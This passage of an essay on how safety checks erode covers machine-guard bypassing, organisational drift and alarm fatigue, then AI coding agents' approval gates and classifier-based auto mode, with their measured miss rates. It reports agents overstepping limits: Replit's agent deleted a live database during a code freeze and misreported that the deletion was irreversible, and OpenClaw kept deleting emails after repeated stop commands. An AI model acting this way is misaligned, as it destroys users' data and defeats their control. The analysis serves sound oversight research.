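DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence on bypassing. That is plausible, but part of the difference may arise because a manager in a company with more bypassed machines is more likely to have noticed at least one, even if managers there are no more tolerant than elsewhere.

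### Scoring the incentive to bypass

If people bypass safeguards that slow them down, designers can look for that temptation before they build the machine. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) describes a method for doing this. According to *MaSeM*, a DGUV web page about a scoring tool, the method became part of ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks. ISO published the current edition in September 2024.

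The assessor takes one safeguard at a time and lists every task that people do in the area it protects. For each task, someone who knows the machine answers two questions: whether the operating mode used is permitted for the task, and whether the task is possible without a bypass. If either answer is no, the incentive to bypass the safeguard is "high". Otherwise, the assessor rates each possible benefit of removing the safeguard, such as speed or a better view, as 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for clear. Any + or ++ makes the incentive "present"; otherwise it is "low".

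A hypothetical milling machine with an interlocked door might score as follows.

| Task | Possible without a bypass? | Benefit of a bypass | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Yes | 0 | Low |
| Clearing metal chips | Yes | +, saves a few seconds | Present |
| Aligning a new tool | No, the tool must move with the door open | Not scored | High |

The machine's door is rated "high" because the worst task determines its rating. DGUV prohibits averaging across tasks, since workers who disable a guard for a rare task often leave it disabled. The remedy here would be a set-up mode in which the tool moves slowly while the operator holds down an enabling switch. Where workers have to reach in often, a light curtain may be better than a door.

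The scoring is crude. Saving one second and saving ten minutes can both count as "present", so the rating gives little help in deciding which machine to fix first. The threshold is deliberately low. IFA's *A new app* (2018), from the accident insurers' research institute, treats even the slightest benefit as a sign of an incentive. Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, justifies this by noting that machines run for 20 years or more, long enough that even a minor obstruction may lead someone to bypass the safeguard. Even a 2% chance each year becomes 33% over 20 years.

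Even with a low score, someone may still bypass the guard, and DGUV notes that company culture matters too. Some causes arise before the machine reaches the factory. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) points out that companies usually judge sales staff by their sales, and that buyers look for the most cost-effective machine that meets the specification. Neither group has to work with the guard. The guide recommends reducing the hazard by design where possible, which may leave no safeguard to bypass.

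### Rasmussen's account of drift

Each bypass is a small decision, usually made for a sensible local reason. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how such decisions can together bring a whole organisation close to an accident without anyone intending it.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described an organisation's daily work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overload. Both kinds of change tend to bring the organisation closer to the accident boundary. Managers can see from a budget when money is running out, and staff can feel from their tiredness when they are overworked, but often nobody can see where the accident boundary is until somebody crosses it.

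Backup safeguards can make the danger of disabling a check even harder to see. Suppose a plant has one dangerous fault a year and three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If a maintenance team disables one safeguard, the rate rises to once in 100 years, but the change seems harmless because the team still has a 90% chance of seeing no accident in the next decade. If another team, unaware of the first change, disables a second safeguard and also thinks this is harmless, the rate rises to once in ten years.

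*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the account into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift. This shows that the account is consistent, but we can't learn how often real organisations behave this way from a model built on Rasmussen's assumptions. The account is also hard to disprove, because after an accident almost any earlier saving can look like drift. Drift isn't inevitable, either. Airlines have competed hard on cost for decades while fatal accidents have become much rarer, and most respondents to the German survey thought that bypassing had declined.

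### Normalization of deviance

A worker who bridges an interlock usually knows they are breaking a rule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a safety limit can also erode while everyone follows procedure, which she called the *normalization of deviance*. The book is a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

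Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design made no allowance for damage from hot gas, but engineers found such damage on a ring after the second shuttle flight in 1981. They analysed it, decided that there was enough margin and classified the risk as acceptable. Later flights returned with similar or worse damage, which the engineers came to treat as normal and accepted through the official reviews, until a joint failed on a cold morning in 1986.

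A limit revised through the proper channels is harder to detect than a bypassed switch because all the paperwork is in order. An inspector who finds a bridged interlock can see that something is wrong, but has to compare a revised limit with the original to see how far the standard has moved.

Engineers need to revise limits as they learn, since the original limit may have been a guess. But a few safe outcomes are weak evidence. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, there would have been an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A revised limit is more convincing if it rests on tests that could have shown it to be wrong, such as test-firing the joint at low temperatures.

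### Nuisance alarms

People also disable checks because most of the warnings are false. The pharmacist in the example correctly judges 95% of both good and dangerous orders, yet blocks about 53 good orders for every dangerous one because good orders are so much more common. If the software improves until only one order in 10,000 is dangerous, the ratio rises to 526 to one, even though the pharmacist is as accurate as before. Every wrongly blocked order annoys a customer, but patients don't write in about harm the check prevented, so managers hear far more about its drawbacks than its benefits.

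Operators who receive mostly false alarms learn to explain them away, as the staff at La Porte did. They may also turn the alarm off. On the oil rig Deepwater Horizon, where 11 people died after an explosion in April 2010, the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed maritime practice, because otherwise a minor problem could have set off the alarm for everyone.

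A crew will soon ignore an alarm that wakes everyone over trifles, so it needs a filter. But if a person does the filtering, the alarm depends on that person reacting in time, even in the worst emergency. A better solution is to have the alarm sound automatically only for the few signals that justify waking everyone.

### Competition between firms

A company may want to keep a check and still drop it because a rival has done so. Suppose two equally large pharmacies both pay for a fifth of the harm they cause, and 10% of a pharmacy's customers will switch if its rival delivers faster. Dropping the pharmacist's review speeds up delivery. With the earlier figures and an attentive pharmacist, one pharmacy's profit in dollars, per order it originally had, is

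| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy keeps the check | 8.39 | 7.55 |
| Pharmacy drops the check | 8.79 | 7.99 |

Each pharmacy earns more by dropping the check, whatever its rival does. But if both drop it, each earns 40 cents less per order than if both had kept it. Patients lose far more, because their uncompensated harm rises from 40 cents to $8.00 per order. A rule requiring both pharmacies to keep the check would help everyone, including the pharmacies.

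AI companies have described being in a similar position. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing so, including publicly acknowledging the change.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and setting shared checkpoints for new capabilities. Perez writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

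We'd expect this if each company thought it would lose out by slowing down alone. But endorsing a shared limit has little effect on a company until somebody enforces it, and large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. The statements are also about how fast companies develop and release models, not whether they keep a person checking a running system. The evidence on that narrower question is mostly indirect. Gardhouse and colleagues report that businesses now use agents widely with only limited or intermittent human oversight, which could result from competition, better models or both.

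Competition can also favour checks. A pharmacy that poisons people will lose business if its customers can find out. The pressure to drop a check is strongest where the harm is rare, is delayed or falls on people who aren't customers.

### When removing the person is safer

Some human checks should be removed. A person may overrule a correct machine more often than a faulty one, as the earlier override calculation showed, and the result can be fatal. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany when their automatic warning systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They followed his instruction while the other crew followed the automatic warning, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now require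 pilots to follow the automatic warning even if a controller contradicts it.

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue more generally in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that adding a person to an automated system creates a new system with failures of its own, such as a confused handover, and that it may perform worse than either the person or the machine alone. Lawmakers often assume that the combination has the strengths of both.

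An unreliable check can be worse than none, because other people rely on it. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers know that a pharmacist reviews every order, so they loosen the software's own tests, and the number of dangerous orders that pass them rises from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. If the pharmacist misses 60% of these, 1.8 dangerous orders in 1,000 reach patients. With the stricter software and no pharmacist, only one would. The pharmacist still catches more than one dangerous order in every 1,000, so the check would look effective in the pharmacy's records.

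This argument supports removing a check only if something better takes its place. Otherwise, the engineers could tighten the software's tests again and keep the pharmacist. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also point out that people in the loop do more than correct errors. They may keep a service going when the machine fails, explain a decision to the person it affects, take responsibility for it or slow the process down on purpose. The formula for the pharmacy counts only corrected errors, so it undervalues a pharmacist patients can call with questions. Anyone who wants to remove a person should therefore find out which of these jobs that person does.

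The replacement also has to work where people will use it. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, which lost money. A later version, with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. A company that tested the system only in its own offices might have concluded that the AI supervisor was good enough.

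### Telling justified removal from erosion

The pharmacy would need to know how often its software makes dangerous mistakes. If the pharmacy counts the harm to patients in full, an attentive pharmacist is worth the time as long as the software makes a dangerous mistake in more than about one order in 6,300. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the pharmacy would need about 19,000 orders in a row without a dangerous mistake. The pharmacist's own records wouldn't be reliable evidence, because an inattentive pharmacist also reports few mistakes. Someone else would have to examine a random sample of orders thoroughly.

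The sample needed to justify removing the check grows with the harm an error could cause. If a dangerous order caused $1 million of harm instead of $10,000, the pharmacy would need about 1.9 million orders without a mistake. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, a good record will almost never be long enough. Removing the check would then need another justification, such as a design that makes the catastrophe physically impossible.

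It also matters whether the operator set the standard beforehand. If a pharmacy plans to drop the review after 19,000 clean orders and restore it after the first serious mistake, it can later check whether it kept to the plan. If it instead drops the review during a busy week and justifies the decision afterward, it is doing what Vaughan described. Such a pharmacy would probably seldom restore the review on its own, since most workers in the German machine data who bypassed a guard for one task never put it back.

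The timing of removals is another clue, which an outsider can check without knowing the error rate. Operators who drop checks after the system has become more reliable may be responding to a real improvement, but if they drop them when orders pile up, staff are short or a rival has just released something faster, the danger hasn't fallen and may well have risen. By this test, much of the bypassing of machine guards looks like erosion, because people mostly gave time and convenience as their reasons. The exceptions are the machines that nobody could set up with the guard working. Those machines were badly designed and needed a safe set-up mode rather than stricter discipline.

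## How approval prompts for AI agents wear away

Users of AI coding agents often give up the approval gate one setting at a time. The software records every prompt and answer, so this is easier to measure than how often people bypass factory guards. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic has the best data, but it also benefits when customers let the agent do more.

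### From asking every time to running unattended

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a website, and the work takes 10 file edits, 15 test runs and 5 other commands. The table shows how this job would run under the main settings described in *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the product.

| Setting | What the agent may do without asking | Annoyance it removes | Prompts left |
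|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read the project's files and run commands that change nothing | None | 30 |
| Accept edits | Also create, change and delete files in the project folder | Confirming each edit, when the programmer could review them all at the end | 20 |
| Accept edits, plus a rule allowing the tests | Also run the tests | Approving the same command again and again | 5 |
| Auto | Anything that a second AI model, the classifier, doesn't block | Approving the remaining commands | Usually 0 |
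| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check | Harmless actions that the classifier blocks | 0 |

Users can also restrict the agent further. In plan mode, it is not allowed to edit anything until the user approves a written plan. A *deny rule* blocks a particular action in every mode, even bypass.

Each step down the table removes an annoyance, and some of the steps are very easy to take. When Manual mode shows an approval prompt for a command, one of the options approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. A programmer who is tired of prompts can therefore end them with about as much effort as it takes to answer one.

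Users also loosen Manual mode without leaving it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

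### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's turns, the stretches of work between its starting and stopping. The rate rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

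Oversight may be eroding as people get used to the agent, but Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how they supervise it. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some of the added trust may therefore be justified.

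But more interruptions don't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous action. Users supplied missing context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and in another 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steered beginners towards approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

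Interruptions are also much rarer than approvals. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message set off about 10 actions on average. At that rate, someone who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. An interruption may also come too late, since a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reads it.

Outside researchers have found that users often correct or reject an agent's work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

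Yet that code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but one possible explanation is that users object to faults they can see, such as a broken page, and miss hidden ones.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of code review, gives some support to the idea that scrutiny erodes with repetition. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not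 become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That is weak evidence, because careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

Both readings are probably right about different kinds of mistake. Watching the agent and checking its results can work well when a fault is visible and the programmer can undo it. But watching can't replace approval for a rare action that does its damage at once. How much safety is lost by giving up approval depends on how well people were using the prompts.

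### Testing approvers with a dangerous command

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because if one request in 500 were dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would still approve 99.8% of them.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

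The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles the results of the complacency and rare-target experiments, although part of it could arise because people who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner.

The testers weren't risking their own code or data, and people probably take more care when they are. But real users also approve far more prompts, over months rather than a single session. The experiment is better evidence that repeated prompts fail than that users catch exactly 13.6% of dangerous commands in practice.

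Users are more likely to reject larger requests that come less often. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of those plans may be rejected for reasons unrelated to danger, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes.

### Replacing the approver with a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company built the mode because users were accepting 93% of prompts and many had stopped paying close attention.

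Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also skips the check for edits to files within the project, because the programmer can review those later. The classifier reviews most of the rest, including commands that change things outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested, but not the agent's explanations, so that its decisions depend on what the agent is doing rather than how well the agent justifies it.

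The classifier's first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
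|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it erase the work's history.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases may also be unrepresentative. Each was included because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that everyone overlooked are missing. The 0.4% figure is much more certain, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, at least for work like that of Anthropic's staff.

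When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the original design, if there was no user to ask, the run ended at that point. Under the current rules in Anthropic's documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

### Ten thousand actions, twenty of them dangerous

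Suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions needing approval are dangerous. The table compares four ways of handling the 10,000 actions. Anthropic measured the classifier's rates. We assume the attentive approver spends 10 seconds on each prompt, misses 5% of dangerous actions and refuses 1% of harmless ones. The tired approver misses 95% of dangerous actions, as the testers did after 50 prompts. We assume this person spends one second on each prompt and refuses 0.1% of harmless actions.

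| Approver | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 1 | 100 | 28 hours |
| Tired person | 19 | 10 | 2.8 hours |
| Classifier | 3.4 | 40 | Almost none |
| Nobody | 20 | 0 | None |

The tired approver spends nearly three hours preventing one dangerous action and lets 19 through. The classifier prevents more than 16, and even if its true miss rate is 30%, it lets only 6 through. The comparison isn't exact, because the testers saw clearly dangerous commands while the classifier's 17% miss rate comes from subtler cases. A tired person would probably do no better on those.

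A fully attentive person would still do better than the classifier, but few people could stay that attentive for 28 hours. The classifier cuts the reviewer's time in the earlier cost formula to almost nothing, which removes the main reason for dropping the check.

User annoyance also influenced the design of the classifier. With the first stage alone, 1.3 dangerous actions would go ahead, but about 850 harmless ones would be blocked. Adding the second stage avoids about 800 of those blocks but lets through two more dangerous actions. That may be worthwhile, since users who found auto mode too obstructive could switch to bypass mode, which has no classifier.

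A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less total harm, because auto mode also lets an agent take more actions by working for hours without waiting for anyone. If it carries out six times as many actions as before, with the same share of dangerous ones, about 20 dangerous actions go ahead, the same number as if the original 10,000 had gone unchecked. The programmer also gets six times as much work done, so the added harm may be worth accepting.

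### From an option to the default

Anthropic at first presented auto mode as an improvement for people who were skipping permission prompts. It called the mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, and has since extended it to most interactive sessions on every plan. The August experiment supports the change for a typical user. A careful user can return to Manual mode, or write rules that require a prompt before particular commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but users who want a prompt before every such change now have to set it up.

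Auto mode also weakens another check, the agent's own pauses to ask for clarification. In February, Anthropic called these pauses "an important kind of oversight". It now says in its documentation that auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Anthropic also examined real sessions its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all use. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026)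 accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also now uses a classifier by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that the classifier is less annoying, but they can't show whether it is safer than a tired human reviewer because they don't include the share of dangerous actions it misses.

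### Replit's deleted database

Some users try to create an approval gate by telling the agent to ask first. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.

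The agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reports. The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. This was wrong, because Replit kept backups and its documentation already described how to return a project to an earlier state, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out.

The agent could break the freeze because it existed only as an instruction to the model, and no software outside the model enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database, which "should never be possible". Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

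In a July 18 post about the deletion, Lemkin wrote that he had started the previous day excited to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". Until then, these violations had apparently not done enough harm to make him stop using the agent. This looks like a small case of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's accounts. She asked it to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting messages without her approval.

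The screenshot Yue posted, which Willison describes, shows her trying to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and ended all its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails. Ending the processes stopped the agent from outside, without going through the model as her messages had.

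According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, though she thought she might have missed something.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If compaction was the cause, those weeks were little evidence that the routine would work on the real inbox, because a small inbox would never have triggered compaction.

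Claude Code's classifier has a related weakness. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything, the classifier will block attempts to publish, but it finds that limit by rereading the conversation. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that set the limit, and recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. According to Anthropic's guidance on permission rules, Claude Code enforces these rules itself rather than relying on the model, so they don't depend on what remains in the conversation.

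## Four cases in which automation outran its overseers

Overseers were failing to stop software in time long before anyone used AI agents. Four cases are especially well documented: overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, a runaway trading program at Knight Capital, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. In each, a stop or override existed, but earlier decisions had weakened it or left it incomplete. Some of those decisions saved time or money, and others were mistakes.

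### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from complications. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), is based on lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could learn little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software.

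The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam about 100 times as strong struck a target and then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

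Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this on an earlier model, the Therac-20. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, which saved the cost of the extra hardware.

AECL also let operators copy values by pressing the return key instead of retyping them, because they had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. When the machine detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which required a full reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times.

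Pauses were common. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The messages were often just "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual didn't explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

In July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five times during one treatment. Each time the display showed no dose, and the operator pressed "P" after each of the first four pauses. An AECL technician later estimated the actual dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment. Canada's radiation regulator then asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment and to add an independent check of the turntable's position. AECL cut the number of permitted retries from five to three and did not add the check.

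On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction finished within that time. The beam therefore kept its X-ray settings, while another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position.

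The patient probably received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose that was too low, because the beam had overwhelmed its dose sensors. The operator pressed "P", and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up to find help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same quick correction, and the resulting overdose killed another patient.

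Nobody could have reacted in time to prevent the first burst, since even the automatic cutoff took 0.3 seconds. The second burst happened because the operator could clear the fault with one key.

AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault after the first Tyler accident. After the second, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked out with the operator how to reproduce it, though he had to practise typing quickly enough to trigger it. AECL then wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter didn't describe the hazard and made the inconvenience to operators sound more important than disabling the key.

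The permanent repairs took much longer. In January 1987, before AECL had installed them, a machine in Yakima, Washington, gave a patient an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A different bug caused this overdose. The program skipped its turntable check whenever a counter was at zero, which happened on every 256th pass. According to an internal FDA report, an AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident too.

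The final repair plan, of July 1987, turned every dose-related pause into a suspension. It also added a separate sensor for the turntable and a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Software has continued to replace such hardware elsewhere. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

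### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs made billions of dollars' worth of unwanted stock trades. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

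The program was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It was supposed to stop once the small orders added up to the original. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

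In July 2012, Knight prepared its router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work.

Knight could have stopped the router by disconnecting it from the markets, but had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Its tool for monitoring the firm's accumulated positions showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had none.

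These gaps saved Knight's staff the effort of reviewing a colleague's installation, clearing out old code or dealing with an automatic limit that might block legitimate trades. Time may also have been short, because the SEC had approved the exchange's programme on July 3 and it was due to start on August 1. In its order, the SEC didn't attribute the mistake to this deadline.

From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were the first warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

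When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building, but the account also held trades from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell what was causing it. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

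In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. It bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The router added an average of nearly $2.5 million of positions every second, so an automatic limit could have stopped it almost immediately, before a person could work out what the numbers meant.

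### Trading limits and kill functions

The SEC already had a rule against this, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010 and which had applied in full since the end of November 2011. A broker with direct access to the markets must have controls that block an order if it would take the firm past a preset financial limit, or if it looks like a mistake or a duplicate. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

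Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, a weaker statement than the rule requires. The SEC found that this wording was unintentional and that he believed he was certifying the controls.

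Knight had also missed a chance to learn from a smaller accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The payment was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in the accident, so a larger fine would probably have given it little more reason to be careful. Its problem was that it didn't know its controls were inadequate.

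Later rules deal more directly with stopping automated trading. Since January 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, advised in 2015 that firms should be able to disable a misbehaving algorithm quickly. The SEC also proposed rules on the reliability of trading technology in 2013, but according to the law firm WilmerHale, these would cover a broker only if it ran a large enough trading system of its own.

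A kill function would have given Knight only limited help. It would have cancelled unexecuted orders, but the loss came from completed trades, and the router would have sent new orders unless somebody also cut it off. Someone must also decide to use the function. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes trying to repair the router, and a kill function might not have changed that unless a procedure had required them to stop the router first and find the fault afterwards. Automatic limits don't depend on anyone deciding to use them, so they are the more important protection against software this fast.

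### Uber's test car in Tempe

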